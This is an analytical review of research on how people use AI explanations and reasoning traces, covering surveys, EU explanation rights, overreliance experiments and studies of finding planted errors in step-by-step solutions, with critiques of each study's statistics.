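In the largest recent survey, *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) questioned 250 end users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Respondents read a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic north pole and chose the three additions they would find most useful. An explanation was the most popular choice (74%), followed by sources (64%) and a confidence score (48%). When end users then considered an answer about the causes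 of a long-lasting headache, the share who wanted to know what the system should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%.

The survey's explanations, however, were far shorter than a reasoning trace. In the first scenario, the chatbot said that it had reviewed several sources and picked the one with the strongest scientific consensus, and warned that its data might be out of date. It did not name the sources, so a reader could not check the claim. The survey therefore shows that people like a short account of where an answer came from, but not that they want to read the steps.

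Smith and colleagues also compared how important people thought each feature was with how many said their usual tool provided it. For end users, the gap for confidence scores was 55 points. The measure is rough because it subtracts a percentage of people from an average rating, but the gap was also large for builders and policy workers. The designers at IBM, however, had repeatedly dismissed such scores because users struggled to act on them. These findings may both be right, since someone can want a confidence score and still not know what to do with an answer that is 67% certain.

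A trace is most useful for verifying an answer when it contains something the reader can check independently, such as a calculation, a quoted passage or a mistaken assumption about the user's situation. But people have to decide to check, and interviewees in *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, tended to verify a chatbot's output when it contradicted their assumptions or the stakes were high. A wrong answer that fits what the user already believes is therefore more likely to go unchecked, even if the error is plain in the displayed steps.

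### Learning to do the task

Fourteen of the 20 bird-app users said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds, while seven mentioned using them to decide when to believe a result. These counts cover only what came up in conversation, so other users may have agreed without saying so. Kim and colleagues suggest that users wanted to learn from Merlin because it is better at identifying birds than most of them are. People may be less interested in learning from an AI system that does something they find easy.

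One of the mock-ups shown to participants was a heatmap, which colours the parts of a photo that influenced the AI's identification. Many found it too coarse because it often highlighted the whole bird. The favourite, which 14 participants preferred, drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched them to the same parts in other photos of the species. Experienced birders teach in much the same way, by pointing out a stripe above the eye or a bar on the wing. None of the mock-ups showed how Merlin works, so participants were judging only the format. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach beginners something false.

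Users can need different displays for learning and for checking. In the greatest-common-divisor example, the post-hoc explanation is enough to check the answer, but a learner needs the method shown in the trace. Seeing where the model stops listing factors could also show the learner why the Euclidean algorithm is worth knowing.

A real trace may be too long to learn from. *ReTrace* (2025) turned traces into interactive diagrams and tested them with 18 people. They understood the reasoning better with the diagrams than with the raw text, and reported less effort. But making a trace easier to follow doesn't show the learner which parts are correct, so the bird-watcher's worry still applies.

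### Correcting the system

Users also want to help the system get things right. Four of the bird-app users hoped explanations would show them how to supply better photos or recordings. One already selected clear side views and raised the contrast before uploading. Three participants, all with expertise in AI, wanted to send corrections to the developers, for example by tapping a part of the photo that the app had mistaken for part of the bird. The practitioners at IBM had heard similar requests. Users of one medical tool wanted to know how it extracted information from clinic notes, so that they could write notes it would read correctly.

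A chatbot's mistake is often a wrong assumption about what the user wants or knows. If the washing-machine trace shows that the chatbot assumed the warranty had expired, the owner can point out that it has another year to run. An answer without the reasoning might not reveal the assumption. Correcting such assumptions is probably the need that a trace serves best, because the owner knows the relevant facts and doesn't need to know how language models work. A summary serves this need only if it includes the assumption.

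In the user study for *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), all participants valued reviewing the reasoning before they saw the final output, but they found the long text of the ordinary display hard to engage with. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) addresses this problem by dividing the text into self-contained steps. A user who sees a mistake can comment on that step, and the model keeps the earlier steps and writes a new answer from there. People rated this display as more useful and easier to use than a standard one, but the ratings don't measure whether they would correct the right steps.

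### Contesting a decision

Some people need an explanation of an AI system they never used, because a company or public body used it to make a decision about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a person to learn which of their personal data went into the decision and how they were used. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, though it could be appropriate to say how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's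 interests against the person's. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right was to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest, which would also affect Article 86 because the right applies only to high-risk systems.

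A reasoning trace does not meet this need well. Many credit-scoring systems calculate a number without writing any text, so they have no trace to show. Where a language model is involved, its trace meets the Court's requirement to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" only if the trace is faithful. An unfaithful trace may still look like the required account. A short explanation written afterwards could leave out the reason most worth challenging, as Mittelstadt and colleagues warned.

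The refused customer might most want to know whether one old unpaid bill made the difference. This is a "what if" question in the question bank, and the dependable way to answer it is for the company to remove the bill from the data and run the assessment again, since the customer cannot. Even then, the customer would learn what changed the result, but would need other grounds to argue that the rule was unfair or the record mistaken.

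### Saying and doing

It is easy to tell a researcher that information is important. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, each group gave every one of the 13 features an average rating of at least 3.97 out of 5, which makes it hard to tell what people would give up to get any of them. The bird-app users said they were curious about nearly every question on Kim and colleagues' list. But when the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find the answers, half said something like "I wouldn't go tremendously out of my way". One preferred not to know, so as not to "ruin the mystique".

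Unprompted complaints give a different impression from survey answers. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) studied the risks that chatbot users report and found that problems with explanation and interpretation made up 1.23% of the total. For many users, the lack of an explanation mattered only when the stakes were high enough to require checking. One user thought the average person probably wanted summaries, "not the entire thinking logic". This low share of complaints doesn't prove that explanations are unimportant, because people are more likely to report a wrong answer than the missing information that might have exposed it.

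A few studies record what people do as well as what they say. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a blog post, summarizes one in which 24 employees of a technology company searched for information with an AI chatbot. Sixteen wanted more detail about its logic and reasoning, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details it already provided. Many participants judged answers by simple features such as length, and they were highly confident in some wrong answers. The sample is too small to reliably estimate the share of people who would open such details, and the participants who opened them did not necessarily check them.

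People can also feel informed by text that contains no information about how the system produced its answer. In *Watching AI Think*, by Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), 234 people described a personal problem to a chatbot. Before giving its advice, the chatbot showed some of them a "thinking" panel for five seconds. The researchers had instructed a language model to write the panel's text, a statement of good intentions. The advice came from a separate prompt, which was the same for every group. Some participants found the panels irritating or slow, but those who saw a version stressing expert guidance and reliable knowledge rated the chatbot at 72 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 62 among people who saw no panel. One said that seeing the chatbot's "thoughts" had helped, because they confirmed that its information came from sources it considered reliable.

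## Experiments on accepting or rejecting an answer

A "thinking" panel that raises a trust rating by ten points does little harm if the chatbot's advice is good. The danger is overreliance, which researchers can measure only with questions whose answers they already know. In most of the experiments below, participants saw an AI system's answer, usually with some account of the reasoning behind it, and decided whether to accept the answer.

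### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually support an answer with a few sentences of detail, even when the user asks only for the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how this detail affects people's judgement. They began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of those the participant finished with the same wrong answer. Participants said they paid attention to how thorough the explanation was, whether it came with sources, and whether ChatGPT's statements contradicted each other.

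In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Before answering each one, they read a reply from a fictitious AI system called Theta, whose answer was wrong half the time. Some replies gave only the answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

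In this table, accepting an answer means giving the same answer as Theta. The last column shows d′, calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed.

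Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both, but the evidence is weaker for wrong answers because the margin of error on the 5-point rise is about 6 points. Participants found the explanations equally convincing in both cases, rating the quality of the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

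Sources had a more useful effect. When shown without an explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and sources were available, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who did not. Some of that difference may be because careful people click more. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every link a chatbot provides.

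Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones, so some evidently noticed the contradictions. However, the contradictions may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers did not plant them and the three questions may have differed from the other nine in difficulty.

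### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right, instead of asking for a yes or no. Across their two main experiments, 301 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. Some groups had multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others had trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which participants did not see.

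The area under the curve (AUC) measured how well participants told right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was rated more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the models' default explanations, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60 (a d′ of roughly 0.3 to 0.4), while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 (roughly 0.9 to 1.1). The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations did not convey.

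The second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version had about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", and gave no reasons.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with no reasons, and more confident still when the explanation was long. Steyvers and colleagues measure this evidence with Bayes factors, which are how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. The factor was over 100 for short explanations against no reasons and 25 for long against short. Yet the AUC, which measures how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The Bayes factor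 for that comparison was 0.23, so the data were about four times more likely if there was no difference between the two.

Both AUC values are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so "I am sure" could appear above an answer the model had picked almost at random. In the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

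The participants did not get better at answering the questions, however. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also chose their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When it differed, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Like Blake in Fok and Weld's example, most of them didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

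### Five displays on hard exam problems

The explanations in these two studies were no longer than a paragraph, and none was a reasoning trace. Palod and colleagues compared a full trace with the other four displays described at the start. The ordinary post-hoc explanation is called "one-sided" here because it argues only for the answer.

The 125 participants, 25 for each display, had finished high school but had no special training in science. Each judged answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The researchers wanted people who could understand the vocabulary of an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

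DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and traces. GPT-4o mini condensed the traces into summaries of under 250 words. DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations from the question and the answer. For the two-sided version, it wrote reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong, in up to 250 words each.

One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. R1's answer, π²/4 − 2, was correct, so the case against it listed mistakes that someone could make along the way rather than a real error. For example, anyone who took a later integral to be −1 instead of 1 would get π²/4 + 2, another of the options. A reader who knows some calculus could check that integral, but for anyone else the list is mainly a reminder that the answer could be wrong.

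| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and practically the same share of the wrong ones. This conflicts with their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers regardless of whether the answers are right. The conclusion fits one-sided explanations better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 4 points, but acceptance of right answers rose by almost 14.

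They also conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But d′, which measures this ability, was higher with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and highest with the trace. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group. Participants judged 60.5% of answers correctly with the trace, 60.4% with the two-sided explanation and 53.1% with the answer alone.

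The trace and the two-sided explanation differed mainly in how readily people accepted an answer. People accepted 64.5% of all answers with the trace and 57.3% with the two-sided explanation. Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, so the two-sided explanation was the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did even slightly more damage than rejecting a right one. If the system were right 90% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, accepting a wrong answer would have to do about nine times as much damage as rejecting a right one. The two-sided explanation would then suit a decision about a drug dose better than a search for a film title.

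### How certain the results are

With only 25 people per display, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. The significance tests in the paper's appendix each compare a display with the two-sided explanation. None compares the trace with the answer alone, so they don't show whether seeing a trace helps or harms.

Two of the tests on people's judgements were significant. The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone than with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 73% higher with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). The trace did not differ significantly from the two-sided explanation in overall accuracy (p = 0.93), wrong answers accepted (p = 0.14) or right answers accepted (p = 0.07).

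Even the two significant results depend on the method of analysis. They come from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between problems. In the appendix's simpler comparisons of the same percentages, the two-sided explanation's advantage over the answer alone is 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, so it could be zero. The interval for the difference in wrong answers accepted between one-sided and two-sided explanations also includes zero.

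A rough calculation for the missing comparison, between the trace and the answer alone, gives a similar result. The difference in d′ is about 0.4, with a margin of error of about 0.5 if every judgement is treated as independent. The true margin is probably wider, because each person made eight judgements and half of all the judgements concerned the same four problems. The study therefore does not establish that traces help people judge answers, but it also gives no good reason to believe that they only persuade people.

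### Familiarity and perceived helpfulness

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows the percentage of answers they judged correctly.

| Display | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
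| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation. They could compare the AI's answer with their own. This group's low figures for the trace and the two-sided explanation might mean that the extra text led some people to abandon a correct view. But the group's figures probably rest on few judgements, since the researchers had picked problems that participants would struggle with.

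Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for people who are unsure whether they can solve a problem. The middle column supports this, but two-sided explanations beat the trace by only a couple of points. Among people who could not solve the problem, the trace had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust (43.9%, compared with 45.9% for the two-sided explanation). A persuasive trace should be most dangerous for these people, so this result is another reason to doubt the paper's main conclusion, although the differences are again small.

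Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of R1's own reasoning traces. The one-sided explanations came from a different model that had never seen those traces.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they did not, they accepted it 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. These figures do not prove that a clear trace misleads people, because participants rated the trace after judging the answer. Someone who had already decided that an answer was wrong may have marked down the trace for that reason. A confusing trace may also be a sign that the model had difficulty with the question.

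### When the human knows something the AI does not

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether showing people an AI's reasoning makes them neglect information that they have and the AI lacks. For example, a doctor may have noticed that a patient looks unwell, or a manager may have met a job candidate in person.

The researchers asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants saw scores from 1 to 5 and predicted whether the company would hire the person, using ten past decisions as a guide. A formula determined the outcomes from education, experience and personality fit, with personality fit counting most. In the first 20 rounds, both the participant and the AI had only the education and experience scores. In the next 20, the participant also saw personality fit. The researchers told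 participants that the AI did not have this score.

In every round, participants made their own prediction, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final prediction. They earned money for each correct prediction. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw brief reasoning, and a third also saw extensive reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
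| Agreement with the AI, first 20 rounds | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, last 20 rounds | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the two | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups relied less on the AI and became much more accurate once they had information it lacked. But people who saw reasoning still agreed with the AI more often than those who did not, and their accuracy improved less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led participants to rely less on their own knowledge.

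A smaller gain does not necessarily mean a worse result, though. A group that rises from 70% to 85% gains less than one that rises from 67% to 85%, but both finish equally accurate. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning raised accuracy modestly in the first 20 rounds, when the AI was more accurate than the participants and agreeing with it was usually sensible. At least part of the difference in gains must therefore come from the higher starting point.

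The agreement figures give an idea of how large that part could be. Each prediction has only two options, so changing a prediction to match the AI either corrects it or makes it wrong. Unless reasoning also helped people catch the AI's mistakes, the extensive-reasoning group's 2.0 points of extra agreement in the first 20 rounds could have raised its accuracy by at most 2.0 points. That group gained 3.2 points less than the group with no reasoning, so up to 2.0 of those points could come from a better start, and at least 1.2 would then come from a worse finish. By the same calculation, up to 1.3 points of the brief-reasoning group's 2.0-point shortfall could come from the start, and at least 0.7 from the finish.

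The loss in final accuracy is therefore probably real but could be very small. The p value of 0.002 for the 3.2-point difference implies a margin of error of about 2 points, and a 1.2-point loss with a similar margin would be hard to distinguish from no loss. Comparing the three groups' accuracy in the last 20 rounds would test this more directly than comparing their gains.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite the AI's original trace before displaying it as "reasoning." For the extensive version, they asked for three first-person reasons supporting the final decision, written as if the writer were still working it out. By the definitions used here, this is closer to a one-sided explanation than to a reasoning summary. It may resemble what some products show, but the experiment provides little evidence about traces that include doubts and abandoned ideas.

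In the published example, the AI advises against hiring a candidate with low education and medium experience. It correctly points out that the company had rejected someone with the same experience and much better education. A participant could confirm this from the ten past decisions, and might then find the advice more convincing. But checking it would not reveal the weakness of the advice, which was that the AI had no information about personality fit.

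### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

If people examine the reasoning, an error in it should make them more cautious. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 people, who each asked a chatbot six factual questions and decided whether to accept its answers. Every answer came with a step-by-step justification, which the paper calls a rationale. The researchers varied when the rationale appeared, whether it contained a mistake, and whether its last sentence expressed certainty, doubt or neither.

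One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the chatbot correctly answered no. The sound rationale placed the city in Florida, on the Atlantic. The flawed one first placed it in California, then on the Atlantic, and reached the same conclusion.

| Rationale | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed | 86% | 3.81 |
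| Ends with a certain statement | 96% | 4.14 |
| No statement about certainty | 91% | 3.97 |
| Ends with an uncertain statement | 84% | 3.75 |

A mistake in the rationale reduced acceptance by 8 points. Changing one sentence to express uncertainty instead of certainty reduced it by 12. Each version of that sentence appeared as often with correct rationales as with flawed ones, so it did not indicate the rationale's quality. This agrees with Steyvers and colleagues' findings on wording that expresses certainty.

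The 8-point drop shows that some people noticed the flaws or at least felt uneasy about them, but not that they made better decisions. In the Miami example, the answer is right with either rationale, so the error about California was no reason to reject it. Most people probably know where Miami is, so it was reasonable for them to accept the answer despite the muddled rationale.

The timing of the rationale made no significant difference. It appeared at once for some participants and after a short delay for others, and a third group had to click a button to see it. Each group had only about 23 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Sun and colleagues also write that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale would, but their experiment had no condition without a rationale.

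Afterwards, participants described how they had used the rationales. Many said they had checked the logic to decide how far to trust the answer, or looked for facts that the chatbot had left out. One wanted the reasoning in steps to see "where the bad information was coming from". Several became wary when the rationale seemed to contradict the answer. Others used the rationale as a substitute for knowledge, and one said that on an unfamiliar topic "it helped me feel more confident".

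These are accounts of what people believe they did. They are hard to reconcile with the finding that people accepted answers with flawed rationales 86% of the time, unless they checked the logic, found the mistake and accepted the answer anyway because they knew it was right. The experiment's results cannot be used to distinguish those people from people who never saw the mistake.

### Whether anyone followed the steps

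The same uncertainty affects every experiment that records only whether people accept an answer. Someone who rejects a wrong answer may have found the error, remembered the right answer, disliked the tone or guessed. In the exam-problem study, people who saw no steps rejected 45.8% of the wrong answers, and people who saw the full trace rejected 46.0%.

Those two figures might suggest that nobody found an error in a trace. They are also what one would expect if the trace had two opposite effects, exposing errors to some readers and persuading the rest. Suppose that a share f of readers find the error and reject the answer, and that the others accept it with probability g. Then

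share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − f) × g

With the trace, the left side is 54.0%. If readers who miss the error are no more trusting than people who saw only the answer, g is 54.2% and f is almost zero. If they accept wrong answers as readily as the trace group accepted right ones, g is 75.0% and f is 28%. The acceptance rates fit both accounts equally well, so they can't establish whether the steps are useless for finding errors or let more than a quarter of readers find them.

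A trace can make readers suspicious even if they have not followed it. Long detours and repeated second thoughts can suggest that a model is in difficulty, and readers can notice them without understanding the mathematics. Palod and colleagues expected the whole study to take participants about 20 minutes, or at most two and a half minutes per problem. The example trace they published contains several hundred words of calculus, which would be hard to check line by line in that time, especially for someone who could not solve the problem. To find out whether readers can check a trace this way, an experiment has to ask them which step is wrong.

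## Experiments on finding errors in reasoning steps

Researchers who ask people to find the wrong step need to know which step it is, so they usually plant one error in a correct solution. Participants then say whether the solution contains an error and, if they think it does, where it is.

### A planted error

The following problem is from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that researchers often use to test language models. A bathroom has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. What is its area in square feet? The working is invented and contains one planted error.

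1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
3. A foot is 12 inches, so the width is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 feet.
4. The length is 120 ÷ 12 = 12 feet.
5. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

Step 4 is wrong, because 120 ÷ 12 is 10, and the correct area is 50 square feet. Step 5 also ends with a wrong number, but its multiplication is correct, so people could disagree about whether it counts as an error. To avoid such disagreements, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well AI systems check mathematics, asks only for the earliest error.

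A reader who says the solution is wrong but blames step 5 instead of step 4 has detected the error without locating it. Someone who skips the working, calculates the area independently and gets 50 can also tell that there is an error, but not where it is. To identify step 4, a reader nearly always has to follow the steps. Users need to be able to locate errors to comment on the right step in an interface like Schröppel's.

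### Four displays of the same steps

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether how a solution is displayed affects how well people find an error planted in it. They used 500 solutions to GSM8K problems, each four to seven steps long. Fifty were correct, and the other 450 each contained one of nine types of error, such as a slip in arithmetic, a wrong unit conversion, an invented fact or a missing step. The 125 participants, students at two US universities, each checked ten solutions in one of four displays, with no time limit.

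| Display | How it shows the steps | Solutions judged correctly | Error located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | All at once, as paragraphs | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepped text | One at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | As lines of a simple program, with the current value of each variable | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | As boxes for the quantities, joined by lines for the calculations | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

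The last three displays let readers move through the solution with buttons. They also put the problem beside the working, listed its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. Readers using any of the three did significantly better than readers of plain text, both at judging solutions and at locating errors. How well readers judged solutions did not differ significantly between the three, so the graph's lead on that measure may be due to chance. The improvement over plain text may come from a feature all three share, such as the colours or the list of numbers.

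The time differences are weak evidence that any display is faster. None of them was significant, and a gap of 7 seconds is small compared with the variation in individual times (a standard deviation of about 40 seconds).

Some of the published statistics also can't be right. Zhou and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups differ at all, for judging, locating errors and time. The paper reports the same result for all three, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004. Different measurements would almost never produce identical values, so at least two are probably copying errors. One follow-up comparison for locating errors has a U of 300.8, but U can only be a whole number or end in .5. The percentages may still be correct, but someone should recalculate the tests from the raw data.

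### Why naming the step is a better test

Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one. Anyone who marked every solution "incorrect" without reading it would have scored 90%, which is higher than the average score with any display. A display could therefore raise scores just by making students more suspicious. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted every student to see all nine types of error, and thought adding eight more correct solutions would tire the students out.

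The scores still give a range for the share of wrong solutions people caught. With plain text, they caught 70.6% if everyone recognized the right solution and 81.7% if nobody did. With the graph, the range is 84.0% to 95.1%, so people who used it must have flagged more of the wrong solutions. They may also have flagged more of the right ones, but about 31 right solutions per display are too few to measure false alarms precisely.

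Suspicion alone helps much less with locating errors. If readers of plain text missed 33.9% of the errors, and the graph only made people guess a step in those cases, guessing would add at most 8.5 points, because a random guess among at least four steps is right no more than a quarter of the time. The graph's lead was 19.1 points. This comparison assumes that the percentages cover all the wrong solutions. If they cover only the ones that people marked "incorrect", more guessing would have lowered the graph's figure.

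Zhou and colleagues took the idea for their colour coding from *HoT* (2025), which shows how much the mix of right and wrong answers can matter. In that experiment, a language model highlighted facts in a question and the places where its reasoning used them. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, either with the highlights or as the same text without them, and had up to two minutes per answer. Half of the answers contained mistakes that the models had made themselves and were wrong.

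With the highlights, students took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for plain text. They accepted more right answers (84.5%, up from 78.8%) but also more wrong ones (45.2%, up from 27.8%), and their d′ fell from about 1.39 to 1.14. If the published error margins are standard deviations between students and the groups were equal in size, the rise in wrong answers accepted is 17 points, give or take 13. The 6-point gain on right answers could easily be chance.

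People therefore missed more errors with colour in *HoT* but fewer in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The students in *HoT* took a quarter less time with the highlights, so they may have skimmed. The displays that Zhou and colleagues tested may have made skimming harder, for instance by showing one step at a time. This is a guess, because *HoT* tested colour by itself, while Zhou and colleagues changed colour and layout together and used planted errors instead of the models' own.

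### Six ways of writing a solution

Lim and colleagues compared six formats by giving GPT-5 a different prompt for each, so the model wrote six separate solutions to every problem instead of one solution presented in six ways. The problems covered school mathematics, logic puzzles and questions that required facts from several documents. Of 140 candidate problems, the researchers kept the 27 that GPT-5 answered correctly in every format, and planted errors in solutions to nine of them.

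Fifty people recruited in university classes took part. For the error task, each person saw one problem in all six formats, in random order, with errors in some versions. The table gives the counts behind the published percentages. The last column shows how many people chose each format as the most helpful overall. Another five saw no difference between the formats.

| Format | What the model does | False alarms | Error located | Most helpful |
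|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard I/O | Answers without a prompt to reason | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step text | Responds to "Let's think step by step" | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Self-consistency | Writes several solutions and takes the majority answer | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | Writes a plan, then carries it out | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
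| Least-to-Most | Splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | Fills in a general template for that type of problem | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |

Participants detected between 92% and 96% of the errors in every format. Detection was probably easy because they saw the same problem six times, so someone who had read a correct version could suspect a later one just because it gave a different answer. Locating the error was harder, and success varied widely between formats.

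The localization percentages leave out people who missed the error or said they could not tell where it was. Including them lowers the figures to 21 of 24 (87.5%) for plain text, 19 of 26 (73.1%) for Least-to-Most, and 12 of 24 (50%) for Plan-and-Solve.

Lim and colleagues report no significance tests, and most of the groups contain about 25 judgements. A rough check with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p value of about 0.01 for the difference between 21 of 24 and 12 of 24. The gap between plain text and Plan-and-Solve is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although a comparison chosen after seeing the results deserves some caution. The difference in false alarms between plain text and Least-to-Most, 2 people against 5, is much less certain, with a p value of about 0.24.

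The researchers also tested Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts on a different mixture of errors from the other formats. For the questions about facts, they planted errors only in those two formats because they could not edit the others cleanly.

Participants who found the step containing the error did not always choose the correct description of the error from a list. With plain text, 10 of 21 chose correctly, and with Plan-and-Solve, none of 12 did. Some of the options were similar, such as "incorrect assumption" and "incorrect fact, rule, or formula", so confusion over the labels may explain some of the wrong choices.

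### Which steps matter

On another problem, participants picked the step that led most directly to the answer (the key step) and the step that introduced an important supporting fact. Lim and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much participants agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Depending on the format, alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the key step and from 0.05 to 0.48 for the supporting step.

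Plain text scored 0.30 and 0.07, so people disagreed about which steps mattered even in the format where they located errors best. They may have understood the reasoning and still disagreed, because the "most important" step depends on what the reader has in mind, while an arithmetic error has a definite location. In the bathroom problem, one reader could choose step 5 because it produces the answer, and another could choose step 3 because it introduces the conversion to feet.

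Participants also looked for a step where the reasoning changed direction. Between 45% and 64% named one, with the highest shares for Buffer of Thoughts and Plan-and-Solve. Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that structure makes such changes easier to see. However, they counted any named step as a success, and a solution of about four steps may not change direction.

### Preferred and effective formats

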